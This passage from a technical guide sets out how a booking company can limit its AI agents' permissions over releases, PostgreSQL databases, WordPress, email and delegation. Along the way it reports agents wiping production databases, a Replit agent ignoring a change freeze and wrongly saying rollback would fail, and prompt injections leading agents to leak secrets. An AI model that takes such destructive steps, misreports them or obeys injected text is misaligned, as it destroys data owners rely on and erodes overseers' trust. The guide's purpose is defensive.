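The booking company should therefore put publishing in a job that runs no tests and uses no cache, and give only that job permission to request a publishing token. It should also limit the workflow to staged publishing, which would have held TanStack's malicious versions in npm's queue for a person to approve or reject.

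GitHub has since closed the path through the cache for many jobs. As GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains, a job that outsiders can trigger may now read the main branch's cache but not write to it. This covers both Cline's triage job and TanStack's measuring job. But the rule depends on what starts a job, not on what the job reads, so scheduled jobs can still write to the cache. If the booking company's planning agent ran every hour and read all the new issues, strangers could write the text it reads, and its job could still alter the cache.

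The company also installs other people's packages, and waiting briefly before installing a new version helps because it gives others time to catch problems. Outside researchers noticed the bad TanStack versions within about 20 minutes, and Cline replaced its bad version within eight hours. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing library updates, now waits until a version has been available for at least three days, except for security fixes.

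### Releasing to 5 percent of requests first

An approved build can still be faulty. In a gradual release, the release program sends a small share of requests to the new build and the rest to the old one. Suppose $r$ requests arrive each minute, a share $s$ goes to the new build, a fraction $f$ of those fail, and the company takes $t$ minutes to detect the fault and roll back. The number of failed requests is

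$$r \times s \times f \times t$$

Suppose the waiting-list release causes 20 percent of the requests it handles to fail. The service gets 1,000 requests a minute, detection takes ten minutes and the rollback is immediate. Releasing to all traffic would cause 1,000 × 1 × 0.2 × 10 = 2,000 failed requests, while releasing to 5 percent of traffic would cause 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 10 = 100.

The advantage shrinks if the smaller share makes the fault harder to notice. But the 5 percent release would have to go undetected for 200 minutes to fail as many requests as the full one, which is unlikely when it fails ten of the 50 requests it receives each minute.

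A short trial is more likely to miss rare faults. If one request in 1,000 fails, a 5 percent release produces one failure every 20 minutes on average, so a ten-minute trial has about a 61 percent chance of showing no failures.

The booking company could use stages of 5, 25 and 100 percent. The release program moves to the next stage only if the new build's failure rate stays below a fixed limit. The deployment agent can stop the release or roll it back at any time, but it can't skip a stage or change the limit. These permissions are uneven because an unnecessary rollback usually does less harm than a bad release.

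The decision to continue should also depend on measurements, not on the agent's reading of the error logs. Logs can include text that visitors typed into a form, and that text could contain a prompt injection.

### Where gradual release falls short

A new build that receives only 5 percent of requests can still affect more than 5 percent of the data, because both builds use the same production database. If the new build saves wrong dates, the old one will show them to everybody, and a rollback won't correct them. Some database changes even prevent the old build from running. The company can contain part of this damage by sending all requests from selected hotels to the new build, instead of a random share of all requests. Most wrong dates would then affect only those hotels, as long as the build doesn't change other hotels' bookings.

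Other shared services cause similar problems. A new build that uses up all the available database connections can stop the old build from working too, and rolling back a build doesn't recall the emails it has already sent.

Faults that take time to appear can pass every stage. A server may run out of memory only after six hours, and the waiting list may fail only when a room becomes free. Leaving the release at 5 percent overnight would catch some of these faults. It wouldn't catch a fault in monthly invoices, so the company has to look for that in staging.

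Gradual release also protects poorly against attackers, who have good reason to avoid causing errors. Linsley considers it lucky that TanStack's malicious code broke the tests, because a quieter version could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. A malicious build that handles 5 percent of requests has the same database credential as one that handles them all, so it could copy every booking.

A published package is even harder to withdraw. TanStack couldn't remove most of the malicious versions of its packages itself, because npm doesn't let publishers remove packages that others depend on. It had to ask npm's staff, which left the versions available for hours longer. The booking company can let an agent start the release of an approved build on the company's own service, where a rollback takes minutes, but a person should approve each version of the booking calendar before anyone can install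 it.

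## Permissions for changing databases, and protecting the data

If the deployment agent releases a faulty build, the release program can bring back the old one within minutes, but it can't restore lost data. If a migration deletes the column that holds guests' arrival dates, the dates will still be missing after the old build returns, and that build will probably fail because it expects the column. A gradual release doesn't prevent this.

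The booking company therefore has to limit who can change the database's structure, and it has to keep copies of the data where no agent can reach them.

### Roles for the booking company's database

Suppose the company uses PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. PostgreSQL assigns permissions to roles, and a role can be a login or a group of other roles. The company's tables are in a schema (a named group of tables) called `hotel`, which belongs to the role `booking_owner` along with everything in it. An administrator could set up the other permissions like this:

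```sql
-- Production server
CREATE ROLE booking_app LOGIN;       -- the booking application
CREATE ROLE structure_reader LOGIN;  -- the migration agent
CREATE ROLE migrator LOGIN;          -- the migration program

REVOKE ALL ON DATABASE booking FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE booking
  TO booking_app, structure_reader, migrator;

GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA hotel TO booking_app;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE
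  ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA hotel TO booking_app;
ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES FOR ROLE booking_owner IN SCHEMA hotel
  GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE ON TABLES TO booking_app;

GRANT booking_owner TO migrator WITH INHERIT FALSE, SET TRUE;

-- Staging server, with its own passwords
CREATE ROLE migration_agent LOGIN;
CREATE DATABASE booking_staging OWNER migration_agent;
```

The application can read, add, change and delete rows, but it can't alter or drop a table or use TRUNCATE, PostgreSQL's command for emptying a whole table. It could still empty a table by deleting every row. The line about default privileges gives it the same access to tables the company adds later, such as the one for the waiting list.

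On production, the migration agent can only connect. It can still read the database's structure, because any role that can connect can look up table and column names in PostgreSQL's system catalogs. PostgreSQL also lets every role run new functions by default. The company should revoke that default, because some functions run with their owner's rights, and a role could use them to do things it isn't permitted to do itself (the "confused deputy" problem).

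The agent has full rights to the staging copy of the database because the company can rebuild it every night. The copy should contain invented bookings, since real ones would give the agent guest data that it can't read in production. It should also be on a separate server, because PostgreSQL roles apply to every database on a server.

### Ownership and inherited roles

PostgreSQL has no separate permission for altering or dropping a table. *5.8. Privileges*, Crunchy Data's copy of the official documentation, explains that this right comes with owning the table and that nobody can grant or revoke it by itself. Johnston (2023), answering a user's question in *What permissions are needed to drop a column from a table*, says that no permission allows dropping a column either. Only the table's owner or a superuser, an administrator exempt from permission checks, can do it.

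Any role that can add a column to the bookings table can therefore also drop the table. This is the main reason to reserve ownership for a fixed program that accepts only certain kinds of change.

The wrong role can also end up owning a table by accident. A table belongs to whichever role created it, and many companies run migrations under the application's own login. The application then owns its tables and can drop them. Revoking its permissions won't help, because an owner can always grant them back. The company has to transfer the tables to another owner.

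Members of the owning role can also use its rights, in two ways described in PostgreSQL's *21.3. Role Membership*. The INHERIT option gives a member those rights automatically, while the SET option lets it switch to the owning role by running a command. In the example, `migrator` has only the SET option, so it can't alter anything until it switches to `booking_owner`. This prevents some accidents, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who controlled the program. Switching also ensures that new tables belong to `booking_owner`. Otherwise the application wouldn't get access to them, because default privileges depend on the role that creates the table, according to the documentation hosted by begriffs open source.

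Role membership can pass through several groups. Suppose an engineer fixes a permission error by adding `structure_reader` to the `developers` group, which is a member of `booking_owner`. With PostgreSQL's default options, the migration agent could then drop every production table, although no single grant links the agent to those tables. When the company traces what each agent can reach, it should list every direct and indirect member of the owning role.

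### The July 2026 migration

On July 28, 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 emptied the production database of a personal website. In a Reddit post titled *and just like that Opus 5 ultracode wipes the entire database*, the developer wrote that they had decided to try Claude Code and that it wiped the database within ten minutes (quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, 2026). The developer had built the site with older models, which had never done this, but that was weak evidence of safety because an agent can have a dangerous permission for months without using it.

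*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site, describes a developer who had connected an AI agent directly to the production database at Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure by itself. The agent used Prisma, a database management tool, to compare the site's migration scripts with the database's current design. To do this, Prisma replays the scripts in a "shadow database", a scratch copy that it empties first. The agent gave Prisma the production database's address as the address of the shadow database.

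Prisma reset all 22 tables and rebuilt the structure from an outdated set of scripts. The site lost its users, reviews and nearly 130 records about the tools it compares. Two tables that the old scripts didn't mention disappeared completely. The agent reported the damage and took the blame. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources but had to rebuild part of the site.

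Antipov writes that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. It may instead have known which database it was using but not that a comparison would empty it. In either case, PostgreSQL would have blocked the reset if the agent had used a login like `structure_reader`, which owns nothing.

A confirmation prompt would have been less reliable. Prisma added one for agents that try to run its reset command (*ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*). But the July command was a comparison, and Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that Prisma emptied the shadow database without asking for confirmation. A list of dangerous commands can easily miss one with a harmless name.

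People make the same mistake. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a Railway customer, azarapersi, reported that running a similar comparison against a production database left it with no tables. Prisma's *About the shadow database* warns against using the same address for the main and shadow databases, and says production doesn't need a shadow database.

### The July 2025 Replit deletion

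A year earlier, the agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database even though its user, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on changes. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Fortune reported at the time that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data.

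The freeze existed only as an instruction. An administrator can enforce a freeze by blocking the migration program's login until it ends, but that works only if no agent has its own way to change production, and Replit's agent had one. The company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible. Replit then began separating development and production databases automatically. That would have prevented the deletion if the agent's credential had worked only on the development database.

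### Removing dangerous commands from the tool

Madden, who works at Prisma, blames such deletions more on database tools than on agents. For decades, these tools have relied on users to know which commands are dangerous. Warnings do little to stop an agent that is trying to finish a task, especially when the error message includes the option that skips the warning.

Prisma 8 therefore has no reset command and no shadow database. Each database carries a marker for its current version, and each migration specifies the version it starts from. If the two don't match, the migration doesn't run. This check would catch many cases where an agent connects to the wrong database. Prisma also labels every operation as additive, widening, data or destructive, so an ordinary program can find the destructive ones.

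These changes are useful, but they apply only to work done through the tool. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process with the production credentials from connecting directly and running any command. In July 2026, Prisma announced plans for a remote service that will run migrations for the databases it hosts, so that neither the developer nor the agent needs those credentials. The service will be able to test a migration on a copy of production and make a backup before the real run. The agent's token could still be enough to request a destructive migration, so somebody has to decide which requests need approval.

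The booking company's migration program can work in much the same way:

1. It takes a script only from the main branch, after a person has approved the merge.
2. It checks that the same script, identified by its digest, has run successfully in staging.
3. It checks that the production database is at the version the script expects.
4. It compares each statement with a list of permitted kinds, such as creating a table or adding an empty column.
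5. If a statement would destroy data, it waits for a named person to approve that exact script.
6. It sets the time limits, runs the script and records the result.

The fourth check needs a list of allowed operations. A search for words like "drop" would miss a script that uses an update to set every arrival date to null, which does as much harm as dropping the column. The program therefore shouldn't accept free-form updates. To copy data, the agent can supply two column names, which the program inserts into a fixed command.

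### Renaming a column in seven steps

Suppose the company wants to rename the `guests` column in the bookings table to `party_size`. PostgreSQL can do this with one command, without losing data. But as GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations* points out, an application may keep using the old name during and after the change, so the service would break until the new build had fully replaced the old one. Rolling back to the old build would break it again. Some migration tools treat a rename as deleting one column and adding another, which destroys the data.

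A slower method keeps both columns for a while. A person approves every merge as usual, so the table lists only the additional approval each step needs.

| Step | Prepared by | Carried out by | Additional approval | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add an empty `party_size` column | Migration agent | Migration program | None | Leave it unused |
| 2. Release a build that reads `guests` and writes both | Coding agent | Release program | A person approves the build | Roll back |
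| 3. Copy the old values | Migration agent | Migration program | None | Not needed, since `guests` is unchanged |
| 4. Compare the columns | Migration agent | Migration program | None | Not needed |
| 5. Release a build that reads `party_size` and writes both | Coding agent | Release program | A person approves the build | Roll back |
| 6. Release a build that uses only `party_size` | Coding agent | Release program | A person approves the build | Roll back to the build from step 5 |
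| 7. Drop `guests` | Migration agent | Migration program | A named person approves the deletion | Restore from a backup |

The copying should begin only after the build from step 2 handles all requests, because until then the old build is still saving bookings without a party size. The program copies 1,000 rows at a time so that no single command runs for long. With two million bookings and half a second per batch, this takes about 17 minutes. The program copies only into a column that the same change added, so an agent can't use it to overwrite older data.

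The comparison in step 4 finds bookings where the two columns differ, perhaps because the old build edited a booking during the gradual release. The migration agent can't read bookings, so the program gives it only the number of rows that differ. If that number isn't zero, the program copies those rows again.

Before step 6, the program has to remove any rule that `guests` must have a value, or new bookings will fail. After step 6, `guests` slowly goes out of date. The company must then remove from the rollback list every build that reads `guests`. Before step 7, it must also remove every build that writes to `guests`.

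Step 7 should wait until at least one monthly invoice run has succeeded without the old column. GitLab removes a column over three releases because its running processes cache the table's structure at startup and keep relying on the column even if no code mentions it.

This method replaces one command with several releases over about a month, which is a lot of work for a new name. The company could reasonably keep the old name. But the same steps suit changes it can't avoid, such as splitting one column into two.

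### Time limits on locks and statements

A migration that seems harmless can still stop the service. Adding a column takes milliseconds, but PostgreSQL's *ALTER TABLE* documentation states that most changes of this kind first need an exclusive lock, which blocks all other reads and writes to the table.

The Build, a blog about PostgreSQL, warns that a migration can block other requests while it waits for this lock. If somebody has already started a 20-minute report on the bookings table, the migration has to wait for it, and PostgreSQL makes every later request for that table wait behind the migration, including requests that the report alone wouldn't have blocked. If the service receives 1,000 requests a minute and half of them use the table, as many as 10,000 could be waiting by the time the report finishes.

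A lock limit makes the migration give up and try again later. With a two-second limit, only about 17 requests have to wait, each for at most two seconds. The Build gives one to three seconds as the usual range and treats retries as more important than the exact number. If the migration keeps failing, a person should find out what is blocking it.

The lock limit doesn't restrict how long a migration keeps a lock once it has it. Changing a column's type can rewrite the whole table and block it for an hour. A statement limit covers this by canceling any command that runs too long. PostgreSQL's *19.11. Client Connection Defaults* notes that both limits are off by default and advises against setting either for the whole server. The company can set them for the migration program:

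```sql
ALTER ROLE migrator SET lock_timeout = '2s';
ALTER ROLE migrator SET statement_timeout = '30s';
```

These settings belong on `migrator`, not `booking_owner`, because PostgreSQL applies them at login and not when a program switches roles. They are only defaults, and a script can change them with one command, so the program must reject any script that does.

The two-second lock limit applies to each lock separately, so a script with five changes can wait nearly ten seconds in total. It is better to run the changes one at a time. Building an index without blocking the table should have a limit of several minutes, because it involves long waits for other work to finish. With a two-second limit, PostgreSQL may cancel the build and leave a broken index behind.

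Checking existing data can also take a long time. If the company wants every booking to have a party size, it can first apply the rule only to new and changed rows. A separate command can then check the old rows under a weaker lock, which lets the application keep reading and writing.

### Delaying deletion

Role limits don't prevent all data loss, because the coding agent writes the application, and the application must be able to change and delete bookings. Delaying deletions gives people time to notice harmful ones.

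Railway waits 48 hours before deleting a volume, Abdelwahab explains in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. It schedules the deletion, emails the administrators, and restores the volume if one of them cancels in time. Only administrators can request a deletion through the dashboard, and they must also pass two-factor authentication if their account uses it.

However, in the code Abdelwahab shows, Railway deletes the volume immediately unless the caller requests the delay. The PocketOS agent sent its request through a route that had no delay. A delay should therefore apply to every route by default, and no agent should be able to shorten it.

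The booking company can do something similar inside its database. When a hotel deletes a booking, the application hides it and records the time of deletion, and a scheduled program removes it 30 days later. The application therefore doesn't need permission to delete rows from that table. Instead of deleting a whole table immediately, the migration program can move it to a separate schema that the application can't use. If nothing breaks for 30 days, a person approves the final deletion.

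A delay before deletion doesn't protect against overwriting. If a faulty build sets every party size to 1, the company can recover the old values only from a backup.

### Backups the agents can't reach

Backups often disappear along with the database because the same credential controls both. PocketOS lost its backups this way, and DataTalks.Club lost its automated snapshots. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion of DataTalks.Club's database, which held years of course data, to a small setup mistake on a new laptop that led the automation to treat the live system as safe to delete.

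The booking company should keep its backups in a separate account, preferably with another provider. No agent, including the deployment agent, should have a credential for that account, and neither should the application or the migration program. Two administrators can have access through logins that they use for nothing else.

The production server should be able to add backup files but not overwrite or delete them, and the backup account should control when old files expire. Otherwise, anyone who takes over the production server can erase the backups. Read access to the backups should also be restricted, because together they contain every booking.

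### How much data a restore loses

Restoring a daily backup can lose almost 24 hours of changes. PostgreSQL can reduce this loss with point-in-time recovery. It writes every change to a log, and the company copies the log files to the backup account as they fill up. An administrator can then restore a full backup and replay the log up to any chosen moment after that backup. PostgreSQL's *25.3. Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* notes that a quiet server may take a long time to fill a log file, and that forcing a new file about every minute is usually reasonable.

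Suppose the company receives 600 bookings a day, or 25 an hour, and makes its daily backup at 2 a.m. A migration empties the bookings table at 3:00 p.m., and somebody notices at 3:20.

| | Daily backup only | Daily backup and continuous logs |
|---|---|---|
| Server destroyed, worst case | 24 hours, or 600 bookings | About 1 minute, or less than one booking |
| Server destroyed, on average | 12 hours, or 300 bookings | About 30 seconds |
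| Table emptied at 3:00, noticed at 3:20 | 13 hours 20 minutes, or 333 bookings | 20 minutes, or 8 bookings |

In the last case, the company may keep even the eight bookings made since 3:00. Point-in-time recovery restores all the databases on a server together, not one table, so an administrator would restore them to a second server as they were just before 3:00. The administrator would then copy the old bookings back into production, where the eight new ones still are.

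The figures for continuous logs hold only if the log is complete. If one file is missing, the replay can't go past it. If copying falls two hours behind, the company can lose two hours of bookings. The company also has to keep old backups and logs for longer than a mistake might go unnoticed. A fault in monthly invoices can take 30 days to appear, and if the company kept only a week of backups, every copy would already contain the fault.

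### Testing a restore

A company can't be sure that its backups work until it has restored one. PostgreSQL's documentation recommends testing the copying of log files before making the first full backup. Practicing a restore also teaches people how to recover the data without asking an agent. In Lemkin's case, the agent that had deleted the data also advised on recovery, and its advice was wrong.

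The booking company can test its backups every month. A program restores the latest full backup to an isolated server and replays the log to a randomly chosen minute. It then compares the table and booking counts with those recorded in production at that minute, and measures how long the restore took. In a real recovery, replaying a day of changes can take hours, and hotels can't see their bookings until it finishes. The restored copy contains real guest data, so the company should keep agents away from it and delete it after the test.

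Row counts wouldn't reveal a fault that changed values without removing rows, so a person should also open a few bookings and check them. The test should include everything else the service needs to start. For example, PostgreSQL's log doesn't cover changes to PostgreSQL's configuration files, so the company has to back those up separately.

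## Permissions for writing content and calling outside services

The booking company can restore a deleted table from a backup, but it can't recall an email or a page that customers have already read. The content agent's mistakes can therefore be as costly as a bad migration, even though writing help pages sounds harmless. If the agent could publish and send without review, a mistake or a prompt injection could have results like these:

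- A page gives the price of the booking software as $19 a month instead of $190, and hotels sign up on that basis.
- An announcement includes a real guest's name and arrival date as an example.
- A page contains a script, which runs in the browser of everyone who opens it. If the website and the booking application share a web address, the script may be able to use a hotel manager's login.
- Every customer gets an email from the company's real address with a link to a fake login page.

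Other agents may also read what the content agent writes. If the coding agent consults the help pages to learn how a feature should behave, a hijacked content agent can influence the code by putting a prompt injection in them, even without access to the repository. Some hotels may also have agents that read these pages.

The company can prevent some of this through design. For example, the agent can write a placeholder for each price, and the website can fill in the current figure from a price list that the agent can't edit. Most of the remaining protection comes from the agent's account in the content system.

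### What a WordPress role allows

Suppose the company's website uses WordPress, which runs more than 43% of all websites according to figures in The Next Web's *WordPress.com lets AI agents write, publish, and manage your site* (2026). WordPress gives each account a role, and the official list in *Roles and Capabilities* includes these differences for a single site:

| | Contributor | Author | Editor | Administrator |
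|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write and edit its own drafts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish posts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Upload files | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Create and edit pages | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Add raw scripts | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change themes and plugins | No | No | No | Yes |

The content agent should be a Contributor. This role lets the agent save drafts but not publish them or read other people's private posts. It also lets the agent delete its own drafts, a permission that isn't in the company's table of grants, but a developer can remove it from the role.

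The Contributor role has two inconvenient limits. It can't create pages, which WordPress treats separately from posts. If the help articles are pages, the company needs a custom role that can edit pages but not publish them. A Contributor also can't edit a post once it is live, so the agent has to write each correction as a new draft for a person to copy into the live post.

The agent can't add screenshots either, and the company should leave it that way. WordPress normally gives an uploaded file a public web address immediately, even if the post that uses it is still a draft. A person can add the screenshots when publishing.

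WordPress removes raw scripts from a Contributor's text but leaves ordinary links in place, so the person who publishes the draft has to check where each link goes. A small program can list the links and reject any that lead outside a set of approved sites.

### What the current agent tools permit

WordPress.com, a hosting service for WordPress sites, has let agents change content through MCP since March 20, 2026. The Next Web reports that agents can perform 19 operations on posts, pages, comments, categories, tags and media. The site's owner switches on each operation separately, and WordPress.com logs every action and enforces the permissions of the account's role. Deleted posts stay in the trash for 30 days, but categories and tags are deleted permanently.

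New WordPress.com posts start as drafts by default, but according to the *WordPress.com MCP tools reference*, the agent can set a post's status to "publish" or to "future", which schedules it to go live later. A policy check that blocks only "publish" would let scheduled posts through, so the check should accept only "draft". Publishing may also send email, because a post's settings include newsletter options.

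WordPress.com also tells agents to describe each change and get the user's agreement before making it. But the agent itself fills in the field that records this agreement, so the field doesn't prove that the user agreed. The Contributor role is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the agent recording consent accurately.

Other WordPress tools do much more than write content. Scalekit, a company that connects agents to services, lists tools in *WordPress MCP* that can manage a site's collaborators, menus, themes and settings. WordPress VIP, a hosting service for large organizations, describes tools in *WordPress MCP tools* (2026) that can activate a theme, create a user account or read visitors' form responses. Those responses are risky for a content agent to read because they contain both private data and text from strangers.

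WordPress VIP also sensibly prevents agents from permanently deleting posts and lets them change only the site options on a fixed list. However, agents use all these abilities through a single tool, so a policy check that looks only at the tool's name can't distinguish saving a draft from activating a theme. The check has to read the ability's name and the other fields inside each call.

Connectors from other companies need closer review. For example, the one in Workato's *WordPress Content Operations MCP server* requires an Editor or Administrator account. On a single-site WordPress installation, this would let the content agent's account publish, edit any page and add scripts.

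A connector can also have bugs. *Agent Abilities for MCP* (Amir, 2026), the record of a small WordPress plugin, describes a July fix for a bug that published posts when the user had asked for drafts. The plugin had only about ten active installations in August, so the bug probably affected few sites. But a WordPress plugin runs with full access to the site and has to check the user's role itself. Before relying on any connector, the company should sign in as the content agent, try to publish a post, and make sure WordPress refuses.

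Amir also warns about application passwords, which WordPress issues to programs. Each password allows whatever the user's role allows across the whole site, and the plugin's restrictions don't apply to requests that bypass the plugin. If the agent can read an Editor's application password, it can publish directly.

### Test accounts for email

The content agent can send a draft announcement to a test list of five employees to check how it looks in a real inbox before a person sends it to customers.

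The test list should be in a separate account, with its own key and no customer addresses. Some services instead offer one account for everything and a field in each request that marks it as a test. If the agent fills in that field incorrectly, a message meant for five employees can go to every customer.

A preview can catch problems even earlier. For example, GitHub's gateway for agents' changes has a mode that simulates the requested operations and summarizes them. A preview can't show how the real service will respond, so the test account is still useful.

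### Limits on destinations, methods and fields

The same approach works for any outside service. The company lists the destinations an agent may contact, the methods it may use there and the fields it may fill in. On the web, the most common methods are GET, which asks for information, and POST, which submits it. The content agent's list could be this short:

| Purpose | Destination | Method | Fields |
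|---|---|---|---|
| Save a help article | Website content system | POST | Title and text from the agent, status always "draft" |
| Test an announcement | Email service, test account | POST | Subject and text from the agent, recipient always the test list |
| Reread a published article | The company's website | GET | Article number |

A program outside the agent, such as a credential broker, checks requests against the list and refuses any that aren't on it. If the agent asks to publish, the program should refuse instead of quietly changing the request to a draft. The refusal then appears in the log, where a person may notice that something is wrong.

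Some coding agents have such a list built in. In January, GitHub (2026) added lists of allowed and denied addresses to Copilot CLI, its coding agent for the command line. The lists cover the agent's own web tool and download commands such as curl and wget. But an agent that can write and run programs has other ways to open a connection, so the company should also enforce its list with a firewall outside the agent's container.

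Two events in 2026 show the risks of giving an agent open access to the internet. In October, researchers at the security firm Adversa AI showed that a web page could lead Copilot CLI to send a file of production secrets to an outside server (Heaton, 2026, *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*). In July, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*.

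The list should also cover the company's private network. Heaton quotes Tailscale, which makes private networking software, as saying that when a company connects OpenAI's cloud coding agent to such a network, the agent "could reach nearly everything" on it by default. Tailscale recommends giving the agent its own identity on the network, with its own rules.

### Why an allowed domain can still carry data out

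A firewall that allows a domain lets an agent send data to anyone who uses that domain, including people the company has not approved. For example, many companies allow GitHub because their code is there, but anyone can open an account and create a public repository.

Agents can leak internal data even without an attacker. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports a leak that affected more than 300 organizations and included billing records. The agents posted the images during code reviews, according to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026). A firewall that allowed GitHub for ordinary work would probably not have blocked the uploads.

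The company therefore has to restrict the account and the repository as well as the domain. A firewall usually can't do this, because web traffic is encrypted and the firewall can read only the domain name. A credential broker can read the whole request, so it can accept only requests for one private repository and reject any credential that the agent supplies.

An agent can also leak data by reading a page, because the address it requests can contain private text, just as a link can. The content agent may therefore supply only an article number, not a whole address, when it rereads a page on the company's website.

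Private data can still leave through a field that the agent is supposed to fill in, such as the text of a help article. No list of destinations can prevent this, so, as with the code repositories, an agent that writes for the public should read only what the public may read. An agent writing about the waiting list should read a short description of the feature and some invented bookings, not the private code or a copy of a hotel's data.

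### Caps on emails and spending

Suppose the company later lets the content agent answer routine questions from hotel managers without a person's approval. The company has 400 customers, and without a cap, a hijacked agent could write to all of them within minutes. If the agent can send $c$ emails an hour and the company takes $t$ hours to notice a problem and stop it, the number of harmful emails is at most

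$$c \times t$$

If an agent can send at most 50 emails an hour and a problem takes two hours to detect, up to 100 emails can go out in that time, enough to reach a quarter of the customers.

If the program restarts its count at the top of each hour, an agent that goes wrong at 1:59 can send 50 emails before 2:00, another 50 after 2:00 and another 50 after 3:00, for a total of 150 by 3:59. To keep the total at 100, the program has to count the emails sent in the past 60 minutes.

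The program must also count recipients rather than requests. If one request can go to all 400 customers, a cap of 50 requests an hour allows 20,000 emails an hour. Counting separately for each run of the agent could also allow too many emails, because a fault could start many runs. GitHub's specification lists this threat and gives the example of an agent that repeatedly creates the maximum number of issues.

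Detection can take much longer than two hours. If the agent goes wrong at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looks until 6 a.m. on Monday, the hourly cap allows 3,000 emails. A second cap of 100 in any 24 hours would reduce that to 300. The program should also alert somebody when the agent reaches a cap. If that person stops the agent within 15 minutes, only 50 emails go out. A careful attacker could avoid the alert by sending 49 an hour, but would then reach only 98 people in two hours.

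A cap limits how many people a mistake reaches, but the mistake can still be serious. One email containing a hotel's guest list can do more harm than 100 emails with a wrong date.

An agent's spending also needs a cap. Suppose a translation service charges five cents a page, and a fault makes the agent request one page per second, which costs $180 an hour. A cap of $5 a day would stop it after 100 pages. But if the service adds up its charges only once an hour, the agent could spend $180 before the service's own cap stops it, so the company's program should count the pages before it forwards them. The company should also check that the service refuses requests above the cap, since some services only send a warning.

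The content agent and the booking application shouldn't share a daily email cap. If they did, a faulty agent could use it up and prevent guests from getting their booking confirmations.

### Retries that don't act twice

Even a correct request can do harm if the agent repeats it. Suppose the agent asks the email service to send a reply, and the connection fails after the service sends it but before the agent gets confirmation. The agent can't tell whether the email went out. If it tries again, the hotel manager gets the same reply twice, which is merely annoying, but a repeated refund would cost the company money.

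Many services prevent this with request identifiers:

1. The company's program gives the action an identifier that describes its purpose, such as "reply to question 812".
2. The program sends the identifier along with the request.
3. The service carries out the request and stores the identifier with the result.
4. If a request with the same identifier arrives again, the service returns the stored result without acting.

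The program should choose the identifier, because an agent might invent a new one for each attempt. An identifier based on the action's purpose also helps when two copies of the agent answer the same question. If the second answer's text differs, the service should reject it, and a person can decide whether the manager needs a correction.

Services usually store identifiers for a limited time, perhaps a day, and a later retry will repeat the action. The company's program should therefore ask a person before retrying after that time.

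If a service doesn't support identifiers, the program can keep its own record, but a crash can still cause errors. If the program records an email before sending it, a crash between the two steps means that nobody gets the email. If it records the email afterward, a crash can lead to a second copy. A missing copy is probably the smaller problem for an announcement, but a duplicate is better than nothing when the email is a booking confirmation.

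Some operations are safe to repeat. Setting an article's title to the same words again changes nothing. In WordPress VIP's tools, deleting a post that is already in the trash only produces an error. But repeating a request to create a post adds another draft each time.

### When the limits are too tight

An agent that can't reach what it needs either fails or looks for a workaround. If a coding agent needs a library that the build system can't download, it may write its own replacement, which the company then has to maintain. For something like encryption, the replacement could be less secure than the library.

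Limits that make a task impossible can also encourage the behavior they are meant to prevent. AISI sees good reason to think that nearly impossible tasks push models toward more "transgressive" solutions, although some of its agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. A refusal should therefore come with instructions for what the agent should do next. GitHub's specification requires that agents have ways to report a missing tool, missing data or unfinished work. The booking company's coding agent could ask for the library in such a report, and a person could add it to the company's package registry.

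Research is harder to limit to a fixed list of sites. If the company wants a guide to tourist taxes in 30 cities, the content agent has to read 30 or more official websites, and nobody knows all the addresses in advance. A person could approve each site as the agent finds it, but would probably stop looking closely after the first dozen requests.

A separate research run is a better solution. Its agent can read any public website, but only through a program that fetches pages and can't log in or submit forms. The agent has no access to the company's private data, so it has little to leak, and it can't save drafts or send email. Its notes could still contain a prompt injection from a website, so the content agent's limits have to stay in place when it uses those notes. A person checks any sites that require a login.

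Open internet access is tempting because it avoids this work. AISI allowed it in the July tests so that agents could download tools. It is now building finer network controls for these tests, and internet access will need a justification each time instead of being granted by default.

The log of refused requests is a good guide to which limits to change. If the content agent has asked for the same tourism office's website in ten different tasks, and a person has approved it every time, the company can add the site to the list of sites the agent may read. If a cap is too low for a busy release day, the company should raise it with an end date, because otherwise the higher cap is likely to stay long after the release.

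## Passing work from one agent to another without passing on extra authority

The booking company has now limited each agent separately. But its agents also assign work to one another, and a request can carry more authority than its sender should have. For example, the planning agent reads issues that anyone can write and then asks the migration agent to change a database.

A simple rule covers such requests. The receiving agent should get no more authority than the sender may delegate, and no more than the subtask needs. If $G$ is the set of grants that the sender may delegate and $N$ is the set that the subtask needs, the receiver's authority $A$ must satisfy

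$$A \subseteq G \cap N$$

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) uses a similar formula and adds that prohibitions accumulate. If the sender may not both read guest data and send email in one session, the receiver may not either. A program outside the model calculates the receiver's permissions, so no agent decides how much authority it passes on.

### The planning agent asks for a new table

Suppose the planning agent asks the migration agent to add the waiting-list table. The migration agent has six grants in the company's table, and this subtask needs five of them: reading and changing the code repository, reading and changing the staging database, and reading the production database's structure. It doesn't need the sixth, which allows it to destroy things in staging. PostgreSQL can enforce this limit, because a login can create new tables without owning the existing ones.

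The planning agent can only read the repository. If it can delegate only the permissions it holds, the migration agent also gets only read access, so it can't save a script or test it.

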